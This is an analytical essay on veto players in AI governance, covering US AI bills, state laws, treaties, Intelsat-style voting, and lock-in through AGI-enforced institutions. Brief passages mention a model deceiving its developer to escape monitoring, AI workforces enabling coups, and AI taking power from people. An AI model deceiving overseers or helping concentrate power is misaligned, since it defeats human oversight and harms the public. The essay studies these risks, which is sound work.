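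Abolishing the filibuster might change little for AI before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Suppose AI rules lie on a line from 0, where developers have no federal duties, to 100, where federal law bans superintelligence. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which is at the strict end, would make the ban permanent and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. Suppose also that the Democratic majorities prefer 60, the fourth most willing Republican senator prefers 25 and the president prefers 10. If the status quo is 0, the president accepts nothing above 20, while the Republican senator would accept anything up to 50, so removing that senator's veto does not change the winset.

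On these numbers, the president is the only veto player who matters for stricter federal rules, unless 11 Republican senators and enough House Republicans join an override. The numbers are invented, but the order of the players is plausible. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump in September as still opposed to regulation. In November, Reuters quoted him as saying that he did not mind guardrails, and Bloomberg reported that he still rejected "robust" regulation. These reports suggest a position a little above 0. If he moved to 30, he would accept anything up to 60, and the fourth Republican senator would set the limit instead.

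Party leaders can also stop a bill by never scheduling a vote on it. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Two senators from different parties, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing the leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A leader who shares the majority's position is not an additional veto player. But some members cross party lines on AI, so a leader may be able to hold back a bill that would pass. In January this power moves to the Democrats.

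### Three bills and a president who can refuse them

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for advanced models to be evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Limit on release |
|---|---|---|---|
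| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | The government can block a model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | The developer needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

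The FRONTIER Act places the lightest requirements on developers, so it is probably the closest of the three to what the president would sign. An earlier version had more Republican support. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for that version, dated July 2026. It would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, as the think tank FAI explained. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, which may explain why Obernolte, a Republican, is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan has said that they are still talking.

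It is harder to predict whether the president would block the MONITOR Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, its licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to new models. But the president can relax or drop his informal reviews of releases whenever he likes, and a statute would take that freedom away from him and his successors, so he may refuse to sign it.

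The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law on the first day of the new Congress, they would begin in July 2028. The sponsors have one Republican in the House and need at least four in the Senate.

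All three bills would give their blocking powers to the executive branch, which the president leads. A president who signed one under public pressure could appoint officials who rarely used the power. A court or a later Congress could object, but the same president would be one of the veto players who must agree on a new law.

A broader bargain might have a larger winset. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that combined new duties for AI companies with an override of state AI laws. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, so the override offered the president something he wanted in exchange for duties he might dislike. None of the three December bills includes that trade. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*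 (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, presents the right of states to go further as one of the SAFE AI Act's strengths. Keeping that right probably helps hold Democrats together, but it leaves the sponsors with less to trade.

Republicans could try to pass their own bill before January. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* in October that some Democrats feared this. One candidate was a bill the Republican leader John Thune was said to be negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but the two seemed far from a deal. Republicans also have fewer than 60 senators, so the filibuster gives Democrats a veto until they take over.

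### What other governments can change alone

A US state can pass its own AI law without federal consent if its legislature and governor agree. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill, and found that all three would require major developers to publish their safety and security protocols. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both also require developers to report serious incidents. Anyone can read a protocol published to comply with California's law, so these laws have effects well outside the states that passed them.

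Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga would call each state a decisive player on such duties, because it can act without the others. Fifty such players make it easier to add rules, but the state bills concentrate on transparency and put less weight on liability than an earlier Californian bill did. A state also cannot regulate military systems or developers that do no business there.

Congress can override state laws only by passing a law, so the veto players who can block federal AI standards can also block attempts to override state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The president can ask courts to strike down a state law but cannot repeal it.

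A federal override would not necessarily weaken every state rule. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with an earlier federal draft and found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader in one respect, because it did not require anyone to have been harmed. But the definition left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Ranking the rules on a single scale from weak to strict hides such differences, which give negotiators more to trade.

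In the European Union, an amendment to the AI Act needs a proposal from the Commission and the consent of the Parliament and the Council, as the Digital Omnibus did. Four governments that together represent more than 35% of the EU's population can block a proposal in the Council. In China, the Communist Party's leadership controls the legislature, so the country has a single veto player under Tsebelis's procedure, although outsiders can learn little from this about disagreements within that leadership.

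### Treaties bind only those who join

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. A government that dislikes a proposed AI treaty can stay out, and the others can go ahead. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines came into force without the United States, Russia or China.

A state that declines a treaty keeps the old rule only for itself, whereas a veto inside a legislature keeps the old rule in place for everybody. The states that want the treaty need a nonempty winset among themselves, and the holdout's ideal point doesn't affect whether they have one.

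Some procedures give states a true veto. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and several have not. The United Nations Security Council can bind every UN member, including those that object, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Barrett reported in September 2026 that technology executives were urging the UN to act on AI. The Security Council could make a binding decision only if none of the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain vetoed it.

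A holdout can also defeat a treaty that it has no legal power to block. Suppose three states can build transformative AI, and each would bear a cost of 10 if it paused development. If all three pause, each gains 30 in safety. If one stays out, each of the other two gains only 4, because the third can still build a dangerous system. The two would be 6 units worse off under the treaty than without it, so they won't join either. In general, the refusal of one state stops the treaty when

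*B*(*k*) < *c*

where *c* is the cost to each member and *B*(*k*) is the benefit each receives when only the *k* willing states take part. If two states could still gain 15 each, their treaty would survive the refusal.

The size of *B*(*k*) depends on the treaty's subject. Rules on how a state's own police use AI can protect its citizens whatever other countries do. A pause can usually survive if a state with no advanced developers stays out, but a state with leading developers may be able to ruin it. Members can make staying out less attractive, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does by restricting trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The obvious equivalent for AI is restricting access to advanced chips, but that works only against a holdout that cannot make its own.

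American consent to a treaty is hard to obtain because two thirds of the senators present must approve it and the president must then ratify it. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block it. A president can make some international agreements without the Senate, but a successor can usually drop them just as easily.

### Building a system needs no vote

Everyone discussed so far can block a rule, but that power is of little use to someone who wants to stop an action that is already legal. If Congress rejects every AI bill, developers can still train larger models, because no law requires them to get permission first. In the bargaining model, the reversion point is continued development, and people who are content with that can wait.

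The position of the veto players then matters less than the judgement of the most confident developer. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described this in 2016 as the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose a system is in fact dangerous, and each of ten developers has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If all ten had to agree, the chance would be almost zero. Real developers use similar tests and watch each other, so their mistakes are probably not independent, and the true difference is smaller.

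A licensing law changes what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so inaction by the regulator would keep the model off the market, whereas under the FRONTIER Act inaction would allow its release. Two regulators with equally cautious staff could therefore produce very different results if both were slow, short of money or deadlocked. A company may also use a powerful model internally, for instance to design its successor, which a licence for release alone would not cover. The SAFE AI Act's tests would apply before internal use as well.

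Even a licence covers only the systems that the law defines. According to Lori Trahan's office (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act counted a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that built a similarly capable model below that threshold would have needed nobody's consent.

Developers depend on suppliers of chips, electricity, land and money, but a supplier has a veto only if the developer can't replace it. A town can refuse a data centre, but the company can try the next town, much as a minority government can turn to another opposition party. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Dutch government has far more say over AI development abroad than it would have in a vote weighted by population.

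### Officials, soldiers and engineers

Political leaders also need other people to carry out their decisions. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Those soldiers had a veto because the plan depended on them, even though no constitution had given them one.

Such a group resembles a chamber with a qualified majority rule. If an organisation can function with a share *s* of its staff, those who object must persuade more than

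1 − *s*

of their colleagues to refuse. When *s* is 70%, just over 30% can stop the work. If machines take over most of it and *s* falls to 20%, more than 80% have to refuse. The objectors also have to trust each other, because a person who refuses alone usually loses the job and changes nothing.

AI companies offer examples of both outcomes. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. In October 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin, the company dismissed three employees, one of whom believed they were dismissed for putting safety first. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement on automated AI development. The office of Whitesides, a member of Congress from California, describes it as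 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing such work. The statement does not itself stop development, but many of the signatories could slow development by declining to work on it.

People who can block collective decisions today may not have that power for long. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone seizing power has until now needed many people to cooperate, and that AI able to replace soldiers, officials and researchers would remove this check. They see the decisive change as the possibility of an AI workforce loyal to a small group, because a leader would then no longer have to worry about how many people might refuse.

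Several of the argument's assumptions could prove wrong. Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, which would replace the old obstacle with a new one, provided that the leader could not retrain them. Machines also need people to supply and repair them, and a few hundred irreplaceable technicians might hold a stronger veto than a million clerks did. Human refusal has never been very reliable. Armies and bureaucracies have carried out many terrible orders, so in some places automation would remove a check that seldom worked. Officials also use the same informal power to delay reforms that voters want.

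While people write the code and run the experiments at an AI company, they can halt development if enough of them refuse to continue. If AI does all of this work, the company's leaders need only each other's agreement to proceed. The SAFE AI Act's provision on human oversight could preserve some of the engineers' veto by law, though the regulator would have to decide how much.

### Votes in a joint project

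Some writers have proposed that states develop the most advanced AI together, which would let them veto actions as well as rules. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis suggested a single international laboratory with the exclusive right to do this work, while its members banned it everywhere else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Without the ban, a member that lost a vote inside the project could do the same work at home.

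*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) examines Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a precedent. Its members voted in proportion to their investment. When it began in 1964, the United States had 61% of the votes, Western Europe 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia 8.5% between them. Important decisions needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 percentage points, so the threshold was 73.5%. The United States could therefore block any important decision but could not pass one alone. Western Europe could also block one if it voted together, because the other members had only 69.5%, but Canada, Japan and Australia had too few votes to do so.

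A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 weakened the American position. It capped each member at 40% of the votes and normally required two thirds for important decisions, which would still have let a member with 40% block them. But a proposal could also pass if all but three of the governors on the board supported it, whatever their voting shares. The United States, as the largest member, therefore needed at least three allies on the board to be sure of blocking a proposal.

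MacAskill later suggested a project in which the United States would have slightly more than half of the votes and major decisions would need two thirds. With 52%, for example, the United States could decide ordinary matters alone but would need almost 15 percentage points from its partners on major ones. The partners could block a major decision only if about 70% of their own votes opposed it, so the rule would give any single partner fairly weak protection and would be a fairly small concession by the United States.

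Smaller states have good reason to want more than this. A state that gives up its own programme and hands over money, chips or scientists has little left to bargain with. A blocking right makes the leading state's promises more believable and makes it harder for one government to turn the project's systems against the others. Buchanan and Tullock saw a requirement for wide agreement as this kind of protection, which matters most for decisions that nobody can reverse.

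Vetoes also block sound decisions. Suppose ten members must all approve a safety measure, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The measure then fails about 40% of the time, even though the members share the same aim. Members with different aims can also withhold approval to win concessions. And if a rival outside the project is close behind, a delay that protects the members from each other may let that rival take the lead, and no member can veto what the rival does.

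The founders could reduce these drawbacks by setting different voting thresholds for different decisions. If stopping a training run took few votes and starting one took many, a few worried members could halt the work without a few reckless ones being able to continue it. If a run instead continues until two thirds vote to end it, a state with 34% of the votes can keep it going even when all the others want to stop.

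## Which arrangements many vetoes would hold in place

Whether many vetoes would preserve an arrangement when transformative AI arrives depends on what it takes to change it. Some arrangements are rules that change only if several actors agree, such as the text of a treaty. Others are facts that one company or government can change alone, such as who owns the most computing power. A few are rules that lapse unless somebody renews them, so vetoing the renewal can end them.

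Five arrangements that transformative AI could affect greatly each combine a rule with facts that the rule does not control:

| Arrangement | What needs joint consent to change | What can change without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of capital and AI companies | Property and tax law | Who owns how much |
| National sovereignty and borders | Border treaties and the UN Charter | How powerful each state is |
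| Outer space | The ban on national appropriation | Who mines there, and how states read the ban |
| Legal status of AI systems | The law that treats them as property | How many there are and what they do |
| No worldwide limits on AI | A treaty would need consent, and none exists | How capable AI becomes |

None of the five expires on a fixed date. Expiry dates are easier to write into a new institution, whose founders are often unsure what they will want later. Intelsat, for example, began under interim agreements, and talks on permanent ones started five years later. The philosopher William MacAskill recommends expiry dates for major new laws and institutions in *Better Futures* (2025). He thinks the case is especially strong for AI rights and space resources. The period could run for 20 years or until computers have done a set amount of work. If AI brought a century of change in a decade,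 a 20-year clause would come up for renewal only after two centuries of change.

### Ownership of capital and AI companies

In a market economy, a company's owners have a right to its profits until they sell it or the law changes. In the United States, opponents could filibuster a law that changed who may own AI companies. Taxes are easier to change because the filibuster does not apply to budget measures. Seizing a company without paying for it would be hardest, because the Constitution requires fair compensation. An amendment needs two thirds of both chambers of Congress and 38 of the 50 states, so 13 states can block one.

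These vetoes protect property law, but people's shares of the property can still change. Suppose the owners of AI companies hold 1% of the world's capital. If their capital grows by 30% a year and everyone else's by 5%, they will own half of the total in about 22 years through drift, with no change in the law.

The shock would also divide the veto players. Owners would gain from the existing rule while people who live on wages might lose, so a legislator who depends on the owners' support would have little reason to change it. Higher taxes seem more likely than new forms of ownership because fewer actors have to agree to them. But if only one country raised taxes, it might lose companies to its neighbours, and a worldwide tax would need every important government's consent.

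MacAskill thinks that superintelligent AI could soon do more than 99% of the economy's work. He thinks the country, joint project or possibly company that controlled it might turn into something like a world government. The AI's owners would then no longer need property law to protect them, and a legislature might be unable to enforce a new law against them.

### National sovereignty and borders

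International law forbids states to take territory by force, and a border can lawfully move only if the states on both sides agree. Few rules have more vetoes protecting them than these, since an amendment to the UN Charter needs two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

However, a state can become dominant without changing any borders. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. MacAskill points out that a country or company that captured much of this energy could outgrow all the others without fighting them.

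In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay about which present events could shape the very distant future, MacAskill also argues that a small lead in AI could become decisive. If two countries grow at the same constant rate, a 10% lead remains a 10% lead. But AI that speeds up AI research could make growth accelerate. In a simple version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its capability *x*, so that

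d*x*/d*t* = *x*², which gives *x*(*t*) = *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀*t*)

If the leader starts with a capability of 1.1 and the follower with 1, then by the time the follower has grown tenfold, the leader has grown a hundredfold and is 11 times as capable. The gap widens only while growth keeps accelerating and the follower cannot copy or steal the leader's work.

Borders could therefore stay where they are while most governments lose much of their real independence. MacAskill suggests that the United States might promise to share the benefits of superintelligence and respect China's sovereignty, and that China might in return let the United States go through the fastest period of development alone. This bargain would be hard to reach, because China would give up its strongest means of making the United States keep the promise.

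### The Outer Space Treaty

The rules for space show that a text can be very hard to change but easy to reinterpret. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets all states explore and use space. It forbids "national appropriation" by any means, including claims of sovereignty, use or occupation, and requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do there.

An amendment to the Outer Space Treaty takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, but it binds only those that do. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) counts 118 parties, so an amendment needs 60 acceptances. Fifty-nine holdouts could block it for everyone, while the United States alone could only exempt itself. Any party can also leave the treaty on a year's notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step* (2023) warned that a formal amendment could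 take a decade and proposed revising the UN's guidelines on space instead.

The treaty does not settle whether a company can own what it digs out of the Moon. Su (2022), in *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space*, argues that the ban on appropriation does not extend to exploiting non-living resources. But the European Society of International Law's *Space Mining in Practice* describes the legality of space mining as highly controversial among states and experts. A later treaty, the Moon Agreement, called for an international system to govern mining, but the agreement has only 17 parties, none of them a major space power, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Equity in the Space Frontier*.

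States have filled the gap with their own laws. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own and sell what they extract in space, and several other countries have since legalised space mining too. *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* describes the American law as a symptom of a change in how space law is made and who makes it. These states resemble a court whose interpretation of a vague law falls inside the core. The other parties could not agree on an amendment to overrule them, and an amendment would not have bound these states without their consent.

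The United States has also gathered support for the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that accept the extraction of resources. Uzbekistan became the 77th country to sign them on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, 2026). Negotiations at the UN have moved more slowly. They take place in a committee that works by consensus, so any member can hold up a decision. In September 2026 a working group there published a new draft of non-binding principles on space resources. The group planned six meetings before the next session in April 2027 (Ünüvar, *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, 2026).

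Barentine and Venkatesan expect the countries that arrive first to claim the best sites on the Moon, leaving later arrivals to work around them. They add that the treaty has no real means of enforcement and no way to resolve disputes definitively. MacAskill similarly expects a practice of "seizers keepers" by default. A country that acts alone, though, cannot make others recognise a company's title through its own law. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, warns that companies may miss out on investment without a stable legal basis for owning resources.

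Some Americans would like to leave the treaty. The American Mind's *Space Law for a Space Republic* argued that withdrawal might help secure the frontier for Americans. But as long as the United States can interpret the treaty to allow its companies to mine, it has less to gain by leaving. The ban on national appropriation may therefore survive for a long time while companies and governments take control of the resources.

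### The legal status of AI systems

The law treats AI systems as property, much like other software. Their owners can copy, alter or delete them, and the systems cannot own anything. A national legislature could change this, and in the United States a state legislature could change some of it. Idaho and Utah have instead passed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

MacAskill expects governments to make some decisions about AI rights soon. Corporations are already legal persons, and as companies rely more on AI agents, there may be economic reasons to give the agents similar rights. He doubts that rights for AI systems' own sake will get serious attention. The companies that build these systems profit from owning them, and he expects the companies to train the systems not to ask for rights.

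Delay probably makes the present rule harder to change. The more work AI systems do, the more their owners would lose if the systems had to be paid, and the harder those owners would press veto players to refuse. A grant of political rights would also be hard to reverse, because the new voters would have a say in the decision. If a country with 160 million human voters gave the vote to 10 million AI systems, and the number of systems doubled every year, they would have as many votes as the humans after four years. Legislators could reverse the grant in the first year or two, but soon afterwards they would need the support of AI voters to do so.

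### No worldwide limits on AI

No treaty limits how capable an AI system may become, and any state with leading developers can refuse to join one. Here the vetoes preserve the absence of a rule, so AI keeps advancing and changes all the other arrangements.

MacAskill sees reasons to expect deadlock. The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each may prefer that both slow down but gains by racing ahead while the other waits. Laws against faster software research would also be hard to enforce. But he doubts that either country's leaders would welcome an economy that doubled every six months, because it could upset the political order that put them in charge. He also thinks each country would struggle to hide an acceleration from the other's spies, so neither could cheat for long without a response.

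Whether the threat of a response is enough depends on how long the contest lasts. Say that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country in every round, mutual racing is worth 1, and racing against a restrained rival is worth 5. A country that cheats gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. If δ is the chance that the contest continues after each round, the expected loss is

2δ/(1 − δ)

This is at least 2 when δ is at least one half. Restraint therefore breaks down if a single round of secret progress is more likely than not to decide the contest. The same two countries might keep an agreement while AI advances slowly but break it when AI advances fastest.

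Limits on power stations and chip production would be easier to monitor, because other countries can see construction. MacAskill suggests that the United States could pledge to cap the generating capacity it adds each year and hope that China would do the same.

### The old rules or the first settlement

In the model of a rule and a shock, a large shock lets the players change a rule, and their vetoes then protect the first agreement they reach. Transformative AI could be a very large shock, so the lasting rules may be the ones people agree on soon after it arrives, and the rules in force just before may matter much less.

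The old rule is more likely to survive a shock that is slow or divides the veto players. A new settlement is more likely after a shock that suddenly hurts them all. The next table applies this reasoning to the five cases. Its conditions follow from the model and are not forecasts by MacAskill.

| Arrangement | The present rule is likelier to last if | A new settlement is likelier if |
|---|---|---|
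| Ownership | Owners gain and have allies who can block change | Unrest makes owners want a compromise too |
| Sovereignty | States can defend themselves cheaply | One state gains a decisive lead |
| Outer space | Large-scale settlement remains too expensive | Several powers are about to claim the same resources |
| AI legal status | Most companies profit from owning AI systems | Companies need AI agents that can own property and be sued |
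| No worldwide limits | Each leading state thinks it can win the race | An accident frightens all of them at once |

An accident might frighten every leading state and still not lead to a treaty, if each state wanted limits that would mainly slow its rivals.

The old law on ownership may well survive while its effects change, but in outer space the first settlement matters more, because the old treaty has little to preserve. Nobody has yet occupied an asteroid, let alone another star system, so any allocation would be new. MacAskill thinks that widespread settlement may come only a few years after people realise it is near. Sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industry on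 arrival.

The method of allocating star systems would decide who benefits. If whoever reached a system first could keep it, the most powerful groups would get most of them. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and a formal plan would depend on the judgement of the people who drafted it. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, each owner could then veto the loss of its own systems. Owners might trade some of them later, but every trade would start from the first allocation.

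An expiry date could make the players less stubborn about the terms of a first settlement. At Intelsat, the promise of new talks helped persuade other countries to join. A settlement with an expiry date would be less likely to last, although its members might renew it. Those who had gained power under it would have more influence over the next one.

### How an early arrangement could last

Vetoes can protect an agreement only while the veto players' preferences and circumstances stay roughly the same. Until now, even well-protected rules have eventually changed because people died, changed their minds, invented new machines or invaded each other. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes several ways advanced technology could reduce these sources of change.

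MacAskill relies partly on a longer study, *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature can keep changing. For example, a society that could only alternate between booms and crashes would be locked in to that pattern.

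Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could keep an institution stable for millions of years or more. As MacAskill retells the argument, a dominant power would first train an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. The power would then either let that AGI run the country, or make every military and police system obey the constitution and stop anyone from building systems that did not. Copies kept in several places would protect the AGI from destruction. Whenever the working systems learned something new, an original copy could check that their goals had not changed.

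Copying makes accidental loss very unlikely. If there are ten copies, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction in a year, and technicians replace any lost copies at the end of the year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

The main danger is something that affects every copy, such as a flaw in the original or a decision by its owners to switch it off. If the first AGI misunderstood the constitution, the checks would preserve the misunderstanding.

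An institution like this would close off one of the usual ways around a constitution that nobody can amend, which is for judges to reinterpret it. MacAskill compares consulting the original AGI to the US Supreme Court asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they had meant. Two countries could also use AGI to enforce a treaty, if each could verify that the other's military and police systems would obey it. A state can leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice, but an AGI-enforced treaty could be designed to allow no exit.

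Other technologies could stop the people in power from changing, which in the model's terms would keep ideal points in place. Leaders might live indefinitely if medicine ended ageing or if they existed as digital minds. They could choose the values of the AI systems they created and perhaps those of their children. People might also edit their own minds so that they could never abandon a religion or a party.

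Outside shocks might also become rarer. Once a civilisation had discovered nearly every useful technology, no new invention would upset it, and better forecasting would prevent many mistakes. A single world power would have no foreign rivals. If several powers remained but each could easily defend itself, the balance between them could last too.

An arrangement that is temporary at first can become permanent. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, and uses those to secure another 40. This works only if the risk of losing power falls quickly enough from one stage to the next. If every stage carries a 10% risk, the chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, is only 35%, and it falls towards zero with further stages. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the chance of never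 losing power is about 81%.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Let *V* be the value of the future and *X* everything that happens by 2100. Then

Var(*V*) = E[Var(*V* | *X*)] + Var(E[*V* | *X*])

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that people should expect to remain in 2100, and the second is the part that this century's events will resolve. MacAskill's estimate makes the second about a third of the total. Suppose the future will turn out either very well or very badly, with even odds today. Reducing the variance by a third would correspond to the probability of a good outcome moving to about 79% or 21%. The outcome would still be far from settled, but that is a large shift for one century to make in the prospects for everything that follows.

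MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to things other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. At least a sixth of the total variance would therefore depend on matters such as who holds power and how they divide up space. The estimate is his own judgement and is not derived from a model or data. He is not confident that the events he describes will happen.

### What could undo it

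A veto restrains only those who need the other players' consent. A state with a decisive lead in AI could leave a treaty, ignore it or dictate a new one, and the other parties might be unable to stop it. Tsebelis's theory would then treat that state as the only veto player, so the old rules or any negotiated settlement would last only as long as that state wanted.

Even without vetoes, policy would stay locked in if one ruler held all the power and never changed his mind. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might later reflect or give up power, but he thinks entrenchment is more likely, partly because a dictator would not have to listen to opposing arguments.

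Competition could also break up a frozen arrangement. A country that fixed its laws and its citizens' beliefs for ever might fall behind one that kept adapting. MacAskill's mechanisms therefore depend on either a single dominant power or defence remaining stronger than attack. Castles and trenches each gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. It is unclear whether the most advanced weapons will favour defence, and this could differ between wars on Earth and wars between star systems.

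Distance is another difficulty for any arrangement meant to cover many star systems. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so getting an answer from there would take over eight years, and settlers would have plenty of time to depart from the arrangement. A copy of the same AGI could accompany each group and enforce the same constitution without waiting for instructions, but it would have to keep working in conditions its designers had never seen.

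The historical record suggests that permanent institutions are hard to build. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimated that a national constitution typically lasts about 19 years. Coincidentally, Thomas Jefferson had proposed to Madison that every constitution and law expire after the same period, so that each generation could choose its own. If half of surviving constitutions continued to fail every 19 years, the chance of any given one lasting a thousand years would be practically zero.

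MacAskill replies that a long period of change doesn't have to continue. He compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while but always comes to rest. The comparison shows that stability can follow upheaval, but it gives no reason to expect stability soon. His stronger argument is that death, invasion and new technology caused much of the upheaval, and that AI might remove these causes. Nobody can test the most important part of that argument until someone has built an AGI that keeps its goals while it learns.

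Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it, only some informal notes by Riedel. Riedel later helped write *AGI and Lock-in*, which supplied much of the missing detail about how an institution could keep its goals, but less about whether rival powers would ever agree to build such an institution.

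## Whether many vetoes help or hinder a good long-run future

Whether vetoes do good or harm in the long run depends first on what they preserve. Tsebelis offered the tautology that people who like the status quo like stability. Applying it to Americans, he argued that most of them like their constitution, which makes policy hard to change, so it makes no sense for them to blame Congress and the president when little happens.

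The tautology doesn't help anyone who must decide how many vetoes to create before knowing which status quo they will protect. That decision depends on how well veto players tell good changes from bad ones, and on how good the status quo is likely to be compared with what people could otherwise achieve.

### Blocking bad changes and good ones

Suppose *n* veto players share the same aims but sometimes misjudge a proposal. Each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A good change passes only if they are all right, and a bad one passes only if they are all wrong:

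chance that a good change passes = *p*ⁿ

chance that a bad change fails = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table compares this unanimity rule with majority voting, which for ten players means six votes.

| Players | Each is right | Unanimity: good change passes | Unanimity: bad change fails | Majority: good change passes | Majority: bad change fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 3% | 97% | 50% | 50% |
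| 5 | 70% | 17% | 99.8% | 84% | 84% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 99.999% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | almost 100% | 99.8% | 99.99% |

The players in the first row are only guessing, so they stop 97% of both good and bad changes. Their vetoes make change rarer but no better. The ten players in the last row are good judges, but requiring unanimity still blocks nearly two thirds of good changes. It also lowers the chance that a bad change passes from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 10 billion.

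Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how many votes such a committee should require. Simple majority is best if members make both kinds of mistake equally often and a randomly chosen proposal is worth nothing on average. Stricter rules are better when most proposals are bad or when bad ones do more harm. Let β be the expected harm from bad proposals divided by the expected gain from good ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally likely, the condition for unanimity to be best becomes

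β ≥ (*p*/(1 − *p*))ⁿ⁻²

For ten players who are each right 90% of the time, unanimity is the best rule only once β reaches about 43 million. If β is 1,000, the best rule requires seven votes. If the players are right only 60% of the time, unanimity is best once β reaches about 26. Accurate players therefore need unanimity only when a mistake would be catastrophic. A step that risked human extinction might justify it, but a change in tax law would not.

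Without vetoes, any one player can go ahead alone. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares two reviewers who must both approve a project with two who can each approve it alone. If each reviewer is independently right 90% of the time, the first pair accepts 81% of good projects and 1% of bad ones, while the second pair accepts 99% of good projects and 19% of bad ones. AI developers resemble the second pair because each can go ahead without anyone's consent.

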